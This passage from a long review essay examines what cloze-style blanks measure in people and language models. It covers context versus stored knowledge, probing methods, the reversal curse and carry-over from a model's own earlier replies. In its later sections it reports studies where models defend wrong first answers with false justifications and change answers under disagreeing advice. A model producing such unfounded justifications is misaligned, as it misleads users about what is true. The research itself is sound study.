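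Either figure is enough to reject the view that mechanical deletion tests only the sentence. Measures of a passage's cohesion also explained 27% of the variation in difficulty among the wider-text blanks, against 6% among the sentence-level ones, as one would expect if the classification is sound. But Trace chose the best predictors from 23 measures using only 61 wider-text blanks, which tends to exaggerate how much the predictors explain.

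Test makers can use the distinction to design better tests. Kleijn's version of the cloze test does not blank out words that readers can predict from the immediate context, and it accepts synonyms as answers. *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (2019) reports that, among 2,926 Dutch secondary school students, this version was as reliable and valid as standardised reading tests, and sometimes more so. Gellert and Elbro (2013), in *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?*, also chose blanks that require understanding the text's ideas, and report good results with 204 Danish adults.

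### Shrinking and shuffling a model's prompt

The minimum-context method is easier to use on a model than on people. A person who has read the whole passage can't fill in the blank as if they hadn't, so the experimenter needs different people for different amounts of text. A model can fill in the same blank any number of times, each in a fresh context, meaning a new prompt with none of its earlier output.

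Keim and Littman (2022), in *Selecting Context Clozes for Lightweight Reading Compliance*, used a model to find blanks that would be hard for students who had skipped part of a textbook. The main quantity in their method is the difference that the previous sentence makes to a word's probability:

$$\text{context gain}(w) = P(w \mid \text{previous sentence, partial sentence}) - P(w \mid \text{partial sentence})$$

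"There was nothing he enjoyed more than a good game of ___" could end in many ways. If the previous sentence is about someone who caught a pass and scored a touchdown, "football" becomes very likely.

Keim and Littman calculated these gains with a small GPT-2 model for a psychology textbook, then gave 50 high-scoring blanks to people. On average, 19.3% of people restored the word without the previous sentence and 47.4% with it. Nine of the 50 blanks were harder when people saw the previous sentence. The model was therefore useful for finding blanks that depend on context for people, but not reliable for any single blank. In 20 blanks that psychologists had written for this purpose, the average rose from 5.7% to 71.9%.

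LAMBADA, a 2016 test for language models, used human answers to select passages with a word that people can guess from the whole passage but not from the immediate context. A model that restores these words must either be using the earlier text or have already stored the passage.

For ordinary text, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how far back a model has to look. They took words that a model could predict correctly and confidently from the full text, cut the text down to its last 32 tokens, and lengthened it until the model could predict the word again. They define the minimal context length as

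$$\text{MCL} = \min\{\, l : \text{Top}_1(s_{[-l:]}) = t \ \text{ and } \ p_1 - p_2 \geq 0.2 \,\}$$

Here $s_{[-l:]}$ is the last $l$ tokens of the text, $t$ is the token that actually comes next, and $\text{Top}_1$ is the model's first choice. The condition on $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probabilities of the model's first and second choices, requires the first to be clearly more likely than the second.

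Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters needed no more than the last 96 tokens to predict 75–80% of the words, even in documents thousands of tokens long. This does not necessarily support Markham, because 96 English tokens are roughly 70 words, which is usually several sentences. Many of the predicted words could depend on a neighbouring sentence, as "Nairobi" does. The figure also leaves out words the models could not predict confidently from the full text, and distant information may matter most for those words.

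This measure has the same flaw as exact-word scoring. In one of Vakilian and colleagues' examples, a model given a medium amount of text predicts "friend" where the author wrote "neighbour", which makes sense but counts as a failure. Their second measure is therefore the shortest text that gives all the model's next-word probabilities similar values to those under the full text. Short contexts are still often enough by this measure, but less often than by the first. Under the strictest setting, a larger share of words needed nearly the whole text, mostly in the shorter documents. So the words just before a blank can determine the model's first choice while earlier text still changes how likely the alternatives are.

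*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured how much earlier text helps a language model predict later words, and how much of that help remains after the earlier text is shuffled. Putting all the words in random order removed 41% of the help at medium range and 84% at long range. Shuffling groups of three words, with each group kept intact, removed 31% and 50%. The model therefore got much of its help from local word combinations, whatever their order. These experiments break up sentences, so they don't settle the dispute between Chihara and Kibby, which was about connections between intact sentences.

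Shrinking the prompt can show that a model needed some piece of text, but not that this text was enough. If a tester deletes every mention of Nairobi from the passage about Marta, the model can no longer work out "Kenya". The minimum-context method would then class that blank as one that needs the wider text, even though filling it also requires stored knowledge. To check for this, the tester could replace Nairobi with Lima. If the model then answers "Peru", it has combined the city in the prompt with a fact, or at least an association, from its weights.

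### Supplied passages against stored knowledge

Instead of taking text away from the prompt, researchers can add some and see whether the answer changes. Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, added passages to LAMA's fill-in sentences. These are the percentages that BERT-large got right:

| Added passage | T-REx facts | Dates of birth |
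|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| About a different subject | 31.8 | 1.4 |
| Written by another language model | 31.1 | 1.4 |
| Found by a search system | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Wikipedia text chosen to match the fact | 62.6 | 98.1 |

Dates of birth are the clearest case. BERT could supply almost none of them from its weights, but nearly all of them when the prompt included a suitable passage. A correct completion is therefore not evidence of stored knowledge if the prompt also contains the answer.

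A passage on the right topic helped little unless it contained the answer. When the search system found a passage without the answer, BERT sometimes corrected a wrong T-REx answer (3.2% of all cases) but slightly more often changed a right one to a wrong one (3.9%).

The passages about a different subject each contained a plausible wrong answer, meant to mislead the model. They hardly affected BERT when a special marker separated the passage from the sentence to be completed, but without the marker, average accuracy fell by 12.4 percentage points. Petroni and colleagues suggest that BERT could ignore irrelevant passages because its training had also included judging whether one piece of text follows another. RoBERTa, which did not have this training, was easier to mislead. BERT's resistance does not extend to models in general, since a single irrelevant sentence halved the accuracy of the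 newer base models that Liu and Chu tested.

More recent experiments use prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts that state something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the true capital rather than the one in the prompt only 30% of the time. Yet without the false statement, all but the smallest models could name at least 85% of the capitals.

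Larger models tended to keep to the stored answer more often, though the pattern varied between model families. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models. Training after the initial word-prediction stage had no consistent effect. It raised the share of stored answers by 21 percentage points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowered it by 13 in the Qwen3 models.

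Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without the false statement, which is necessary for interpreting the results. Some small models almost always accepted a false statement about who wrote a book, but they could not name any of the books' authors without it. Their acceptance is therefore not evidence of trust in the prompt, since they had no competing answer to give.

Prompt details unrelated to the fact also changed the outcome. In one model, beginning the final sentence with "Of course" instead of using the question-and-answer format changed the share of stored answers by 95 percentage points. Adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in the model Pythia-2.8B. The same kind of filler lowered that share by up to 39 points in some models from other families. Only a fluent passage elaborating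 on the false claim affected every model in the same direction, making the false answer more likely by a median of 19 points.

This sensitivity may help explain why general statements about such conflicts contradict each other. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes studies in which models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which models followed such text 96% of the time. The passages in that experiment were fluent, whereas some earlier studies only swapped one name for another, which can make a text implausible. In the paper's own tests of five models, four followed a single supplied passage at least 94% of the time, about as often when their confidence in the original fact was high as when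 it was low. A model that repeats a false statement from the prompt may therefore still have the correct fact firmly stored.

Even irrelevant text can suppress a stored answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but is asked to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. In experiments from 2024 with six models, supplied text made the models abandon a trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the text was relevant. Liu and Chu measured a far smaller loss in instruction-tuned models after one irrelevant sentence, so the size of the effect depends on the model and the set-up.

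Some prompts require both the passage and the model's own knowledge. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests with "complementary" passages, which do not contain the answer but let a model work it out if it has the missing fact. The "Kenya" blank in the Marta example is of this kind. A wrong answer there could mean that the model lacks the fact about Nairobi, or that it failed to connect that fact with the passage. Asking which country Nairobi is in, in a separate prompt, would help distinguish the two, provided the new prompt contains no other text from the old one, including anything the model said.

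## What stored knowledge contributes to the answer

To restore "Kenya" in the passage about Marta, a reader has to know something the passage leaves out. Other blanks depend on knowledge less obviously, because a reader who knows the subject can more easily guess what the writer meant. To measure how much knowledge helps people, researchers have changed what readers know, compared cloze scores with knowledge tests, and rewritten passages to suit their readers.

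### The same blanks before and after study

In the before-and-after design, people fill in blanks, study the topic, and then fill in the same blanks again. The experimenter treats the rise in their scores as knowledge gained. Taylor (1957) used this design in *"Cloze" readability scores as indices of individual differences in comprehension and aptitude*, with three groups of 58 people, who also took a knowledge test beforehand. Their scores on the cloze test, the knowledge test and a US military aptitude test all correlated positively. Coleman and Miller (1968) also used a before-and-after difference, to measure how much information people gain from reading prose.

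Scores can rise for other reasons. Someone who has already struggled with a blank may think of a better word the second time. A comparison group that fills in the blanks twice without studying allows the experimenter to subtract this practice effect:

$$\text{knowledge gained} = (A_{\text{study}} - B_{\text{study}}) - (A_{\text{no study}} - B_{\text{no study}})$$

Here $B$ is a group's average score before the study period and $A$ is its average afterwards.

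Memory for wording is harder to remove. People who study the passage that the blanks come from may remember a sentence without having understood it. Study material that gives the same facts in different words would reduce this problem.

### Cloze scores beside knowledge tests

Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2000), in *Explorations of crystallized intelligence*, compared cloze tests with tests of knowledge. They gave 167 adults, aged 18 to 69, four cloze passages with every fifth word missing, and accepted any word that fitted. Three passages came from college textbooks on US history, US literature and biology, and the fourth was a story. The participants also took knowledge tests in the three textbook subjects and in technology. Five further tests measured crystallised intelligence, which is roughly the verbal ability and general knowledge that people build up through education and experience.

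The combined cloze score correlated 0.68 with the combined knowledge score, so each accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. But the five crystallised-intelligence tests alone accounted for 62% of the variation in knowledge, and adding the cloze scores did not significantly improve the prediction.

The cloze tests picked up no detectable knowledge beyond what the other five tests had already measured. This doesn't establish that cloze tests measure verbal ability instead of knowledge. One of the five was a test of general information and two others tested vocabulary, so controlling for them removes a lot of knowledge along with the verbal ability.

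If specific knowledge matters, scores on a biology passage should predict knowledge of biology better than scores on a history passage do. Ackerman and colleagues published the correlations needed to check this, though they did not focus on the question.

| Knowledge test | History passage | Literature passage | Biology passage | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
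| US literature | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Biology | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For the three textbook passages, the correlations average 0.54 when the passage and the knowledge test cover the same subject and 0.49 when they don't. The difference is in the expected direction but very small, and scores on the literature passage predicted knowledge of biology slightly better than scores on the biology passage did. The biology row is the least reliable, since the average score on that knowledge test was only 13 out of 73. Fixed-ratio deletion probably explains part of the weak result, because it removes function words, which readers can restore without knowing the subject.

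Ackerman and colleagues also tested a second version, in which people heard the whole passage read aloud before they saw the blanks. These scores correlated more strongly with knowledge (0.73) and explained a further 1.8% of the variation after the five other tests, so this version did not measure memory alone. This may be because people remember more of a text when they already know the subject. If so, the score after study in a before-and-after experiment also depends on what people knew at the start.

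### Familiar names

Tetsuro Chihara, who had worked on the 1977 scrambling experiment, ran a different experiment with Sakurai and Oller in 1989. They replaced some names and other terms in English passages with ones familiar to Japanese students, and left the tests otherwise unchanged. The students scored higher on the adapted passages.

Sasaki (2000) partly repeated the experiment with 60 Japanese students of similar reading ability. Each took either the original or a culturally familiar version, described their thinking as they worked, and recalled the passage afterwards. Students who took the familiar version attempted more blanks, generally understood the text better, and scored higher.

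These experiments, like Mayer's finding on prior knowledge, show that knowledge can help with blanks that don't test a particular fact. A reader who recognises the setting has a better idea of what people are likely to do there. But they can't show whether a reader who fills in a given blank correctly knew the answer or only expected something like it. Testers of language models face the same problem when a model guesses an answer from a name.

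### Correct completions as a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues called their LAMA scores a lower bound on a model's knowledge because a hand-written template may not be the best wording for drawing out a fact. A model that fails with one wording might succeed with another.

Other researchers then looked for better prompts. One group mined and paraphrased text to find new wordings, and another had a program search for any string of words that produced correct answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words at all. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. They put vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ between the subject and the blank and adjusted the numbers to maximise

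$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r} \log P(o \mid s, v_1, \dots, v_m)$$

where $D_r$ is a set of training facts for one relation, each with a subject $s$ and an object $o$. The model's own weights stay fixed. This raised the LAMA score of BERT-base from 31.1% with hand-written templates to 48.6%.

Zhong and colleagues showed that improvement on LAMA can come from the training facts rather than from the language model, even though none of those facts appear in the test. They trained a simple word-counting program on the same facts, with no language model, and it answered 24.6% of LAMA correctly. For example, it learned that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. Researchers had assumed that any improvement came from the model, since learning where Dante was born doesn't tell you where John Donne was born.

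To test whether prompts could exploit such patterns, they trained prompts for a control model, a copy of BERT with random weights and so no stored facts. On a slightly reduced test set, the control model got 19.9% right and the real BERT got 50.8%. Nearly all of the control model's correct answers came from giving the most common answer for the relation.

Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts that BERT has stored, because BERT may also have stored many of the facts that the control model guessed. Zhong and colleagues instead divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the word-counting program or either of two BERT models with randomised weights could predict it after training on the other facts, and as hard otherwise.

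| How researchers made the prompt | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| Program searched for words | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Trained vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The program that searched for words gained 27 points over hand-written prompts on the easy facts but only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from learning the test's patterns. With one of its prompts, "[S] explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. The trained vectors gained almost 9 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that a prompt can draw out facts that a hand-written template misses. However, a more capable program might be able to guess some of the hard facts too.

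Small changes in wording can have a similar effect without training any vectors. Adding "a" before the blank in "[S] has the position of ___" raised the share of prompts that BERT answered with "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" was correct for only 27.3%. The version with "a" had been selected for its accuracy on training facts.

The lower-bound argument considers only the facts that a model has stored but fails to produce, and leaves out lucky guesses. Suppose a model has stored a share $k$ of the facts, recalls a share $r$ of those, and guesses right on a share $g$ of everything it doesn't recall. Then

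$$\text{score} = kr + (1 - kr)\,g$$

With invented values of $k = 0.20$, $r = 0.70$ and $g = 0.20$, the score is about 31%, although the model has stored only 20% of the facts. The score is a lower bound on the share of facts stored only if correct guesses don't outnumber the stored facts the model fails to recall, and we can't tell from the score alone whether they do.

### The same fact in different words

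The other half of the argument, that a wrong completion doesn't prove a fact is missing, has held up better. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote and collected 328 templates for 38 relations, to ask for the same fact in about nine ways. For example, "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___" should get the same answer. They measured consistency as the share of template pairs for which the model gives the same object, whether or not it is correct. To make the task easier, they let models choose only from the possible objects for each relation.

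| | BERT-large | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original template | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Correct with at least one template | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| Correct with every template | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Same answer to a pair of templates | 61.1% | 100% |

BERT could produce many facts with one wording that it missed with another. But 65.7% is probably too high an estimate of what it had stored, because nine attempts give a model more chances to guess right. Requiring a correct answer every time doesn't rule out lucky guesses either, because a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent. BERT beat that program by only about six points on this strictest measure. BERT was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%), as one would expect if some of its answers came from stored facts.

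Recent models seem to handle rewording much better. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models questions that closely followed the source text and questions in more natural wording, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons. However, they compared overall distributions of scores, which could match even if a model changed its answers about individual facts.

### The same fact in reverse

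Changing which part of a fact is missing can matter much more. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". This is a before-and-after design with training in place of study, and because the facts were invented, the model can't have known them beforehand. Each set had 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each that always kept the name and description in the same order.

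| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on statements that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name when prompted with the description, so no method of ranking answers by probability would have recovered the fact. Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in retrieving the fact from the weights, not in handling the logic of the sentence.

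Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. They suspected that GPT-4's training data rarely mentions the parent first, but they could not inspect that data, so these results are less direct evidence.

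*The Reversal Curse* left open whether masked models such as BERT have the same problem. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained BERT-large and the autoregressive model Gemma 3 4B on facts about a similar set of invented celebrities. The training data gave many facts in both orders, to teach the models that the relation is reversible, but gave the test facts in only one order. When tested in the reverse order, Gemma scored close to zero and BERT scored 86.4%.

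BERT's advantage comes from what it is trained to predict. Hiding the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" makes the model predict the director from the film, which is the reverse question. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the name during training, BERT's reverse score fell to zero. They also found that the model's internal states for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. BERT seems to have stored each direction separately, though their method could have missed a more complicated connection between the two.

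*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes reversal failures to word order in training, not to an inability to understand inverse relations such as "parent of" and "child of". When the training text contained both orders, models did almost equally well in the two directions.

Current models do better on ordinary facts, which probably occur in many texts and in both orders. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, by Calderon and colleagues' definition, when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. The gap disappeared in multiple-choice form, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, which ask for the subject. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

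A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without having stored the link in the direction the question asks for. For example, if a question asks which band played its first gig at a particular club and "Oasis" is among the choices, the model could check it in the direction it learned, from the band to the club. It would not need a stored link from the club to the band. Whether or not models do this, a blank in place of the subject and a blank in place of the object are different tests, and a wrong answer to one is weak evidence about the other.

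Rare facts show a similar gap between storage and recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages in the test and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reasoning before answering helped the leading models produce 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning mainly improved guessing, this difference would probably be smaller, although a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack related facts it could reason from.

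### Telling recall from guessing

A tester who wants to count only recalled facts has to exclude correct guesses. Saynova and colleagues propose to sort completions with three questions:

1. Is the answer the right kind of thing, such as a place after "was born in"? If not, the model is just continuing the text.
2. Does the same answer come up across paraphrases? If not, it counts as guesswork.
3. Could the answer come from a cue in the name or template, without any memory of the fact? If so, it counts as a rule of thumb, or "heuristic".

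An answer counts as exact recall only if it is correct, passes all three tests, and is about a subject the model has probably memorised. Nobody can look up what a model has memorised, so the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page was used as a stand-in. By this measure, GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised 365 of the 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had assumed it recalled.

They then used causal tracing to check whether these categories correspond to different processes inside a model. In causal tracing, the experimenter scrambles the model's representation of the subject, which makes the original answer less likely, then restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery means the restored state matters for the answer.

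For exact recall, the most important states were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. For answers based on cues, no single position stood out. A small classifier given only the tracing results sorted completions into the four categories with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

This supports the distinction between recall and guessing, but the classifier is wrong too often to be relied on for any single answer. Saynova and colleagues also found errors in its training labels, where their filters had missed some cue-based answers. Averages can also mislead, because when they mixed the three kinds of factual answer in equal parts, the combined result looked like exact recall even though two thirds of the answers were not.

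### Knowledge that a model ranks correctly but rarely produces

Excluding guesses deals with correct answers. To look for knowledge behind wrong ones, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, stopped judging a model by the one answer it produces. They define its knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

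Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ to the question $q$. $S$ is a method of scoring answers, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. A result of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The result depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal methods can use the model's intermediate calculations. Gekhman and colleagues' internal method uses an activation probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is correct. They call knowledge "hidden" if an internal method ranks answers better than any external one.

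One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B's probabilities of generating each answer ranked "BMW" first and put three pairs in the right order. Its "True" probabilities ordered five pairs correctly, and the activation probe ordered all eight correctly.

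The researchers ran this comparison on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better than every external method in all twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative improvement over the best external method was 40%, with 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

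In about 7% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the standard answer a probability below 1%, but the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Testing only what the model writes would miss these facts, even with 1,000 attempts per question.

Some of this may not be the model's own knowledge, because the probe learned from about 2,000 other questions on the same four relations. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that these questions did not give away the test answers, but the probe could still have learned useful patterns from them, as Zhong and colleagues' trained prompts did from facts outside the test. In the Volvo example, a rule that favours answers containing a word from the question would produce the same perfect ranking. It would be much less useful for authors or record labels, so it can't easily explain the whole gap.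 Training the same kind of probe on a model with random weights would show how much such patterns contribute.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

People often fail to produce a word they know until someone gives them its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a similar cue by starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. On English tests, among questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected 40–50% in most models, including the largest ones tested, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy.

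However, the first token is also a hint. If a model has to name a city and is given "Mel", it may answer "Melbourne" without having stored the fact. The hint was less useful in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and so gives less information.

To separate recognition from the effect of the hint, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. When they reasoned without a hint, the models could also correct most of the errors that the token had corrected, so many of those errors were probably failures of recall, though not necessarily all.

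Training can help a model produce some of these answers. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model for the correct answers it occasionally gives, makes those answers reliable without adding new facts. The method depends on the model sometimes giving the right answer, so it would have nothing to reward for the facts that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced in 1,000 attempts.

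Some apparent failures of recall are problems with how the answer is presented. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined questions that a model answered correctly before further training but was marked wrong on afterwards. Most of the new answers were in the wrong format or too wordy, rather than clearly wrong. Exact-word scoring would count these facts as lost.

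## How a model's earlier statement changes the word it puts in the blank

An assistant that has called Sydney the capital of Australia may write "Sydney" in a later blank only because its earlier reply is still in the prompt.

### How a model's own words reach its next answer

The tokens from which an autoregressive model predicts the next one include those it has just produced. Huang and Chen (2025), in *Delta*, write the probability of the next token in this form:

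$$P(y_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here the $x$ terms are the prompt tokens and the $y$ terms are the tokens the model has generated so far. The model processes them as a single sequence, using the same calculation for both. When the user sends another message, the whole conversation becomes the new prompt. The weights stay the same throughout, so an earlier answer can affect a later one only through the text.

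A model's earlier answer of "Sydney" therefore affects its next answer as part of the text, just as a sentence pasted in by the user would. But chat software also adds tokens to the text that mark who wrote each message, so the same words can have a different effect under the user's label than under the model's.

Carry-over is the change in a model's completion caused by its own earlier statement being in the prompt. For a candidate answer $a$, one can measure it as

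$$\text{carry-over}(a) = \log P(a \mid q, H_{\text{with claim}}) - \log P(a \mid q, H_{\text{without claim}})$$

where $q$ is the cloze item and $H$ is the conversation before it. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.60 with the earlier claim in the prompt and 0.15 without it (invented numbers), the claim has made the word four times as likely, and the carry-over is 1.39.

Some of the effect of an earlier statement is copying, since a model tends to repeat words already in the prompt. Some is consistency, since most people in the training text don't contradict what they just said, and the model is likely to continue the conversation the same way. A blank in the same conversation may therefore measure copying or consistency rather than what the model has stored.

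### Defending a wrong first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. These questions take several steps to work out, but the models usually answered before explaining, as people usually do. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%.

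ChatGPT's early answers were right for 40% of the questions, and GPT-4's for only 17%. After a wrong answer, the models always tried to justify it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 10733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3577. In a new session, it correctly answered that 10733 is not divisible by 3. When asked about their false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this "hallucination snowballing", where one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

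A false claim in an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored a false fact. The evidence that the first word caused the later errors is less direct, because the experiment did not test the effect of changing that word. Checking whether 3 divides a number is also easier than deciding whether the number is prime. The correct reply to a check on a false claim is always "no", so a habit of answering "no" would raise both percentages. But such a habit can't explain the senator and flight questions, where the models first wrongly answered "yes".

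Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and most of the errors on the other questions. But in 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still went wrong, its reasoning contained a claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked about it separately. Both models are long out of date, and current ones usually reason before they answer.

### Showing or hiding the earlier choice

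Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, varied whether a model was shown its earlier answer. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. Half the conditions showed the first answer, and the other half replaced it with "xx". The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

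| Condition | First answer visible | First answer replaced by "xx" |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Advice that disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with latitudes in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When the advice was blank and the first answer was visible, the model never changed its answer. Showing the model its first answer also made it overconfident by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, the model's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

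The last row of the table suggests that consistency matters more here than the presence of a word, since the effect disappeared when the model was told that another model had given the answer. But both options were visible in every condition, so this design would show little of the general tendency to favour words already in the prompt. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them.

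Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model simply copies its earlier answer by asking which of two numbers was even and sometimes replacing the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed its answer 74.5% of the time when shown the wrong one, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer, so it was still taking the question into account. But this question is easy, and a model that is unsure of a fact may rely more on what it appears to have said.

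Advice that disagreed with the model's first answer had a large effect in the other direction. With that answer hidden, it lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. If a user has objected to a claim, a new answer in the same conversation may therefore reflect the objection. But a changed answer doesn't prove outside influence. Even with the first answer hidden and no advice, the model sometimes changed its answer, because its answers were sampled at random and the prompt was slightly different. Those changes are the baseline, and carry-over is the difference from it.

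### The same error under two labels

In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same error appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. A model that corrects the error in one place but not the other must have the knowledge to correct it. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

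Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. A model with this blind spot that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would do so only 28% of the time after the same error in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The errors ranged from simple wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes in longer mathematical solutions.

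These figures exaggerate the problem for a tester who poses a blank later in the conversation. When the error was in the user's message, the model began a new reply, but when it was in the model's own text, the model had to either continue from the error or stop there, as if it had finished answering. The design can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of this position.

The model also had not made the planted errors itself. When real mistakes from models' own output appeared in a user's message, models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or may have failed to use what they knew. Carry-over therefore doesn't explain most wrong answers, or at least this test can't show that it does.

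Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the blind spot to training, since most of the training conversations for ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "however", while those for reasoning models contain many. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

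### Errors that build up over a conversation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong. They scored only whether each new total followed correctly from the previous one, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

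Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. It also fell somewhat when the history had no errors, which shows that length alone does some harm. Larger models were no less affected by their earlier errors than smaller ones, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected at all. This agrees with Tsui's results.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested a simpler kind of dependence. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a series of records and numbered each reply. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then secretly raised one number in the history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and never returned to the true count. When a reminder of the true number came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

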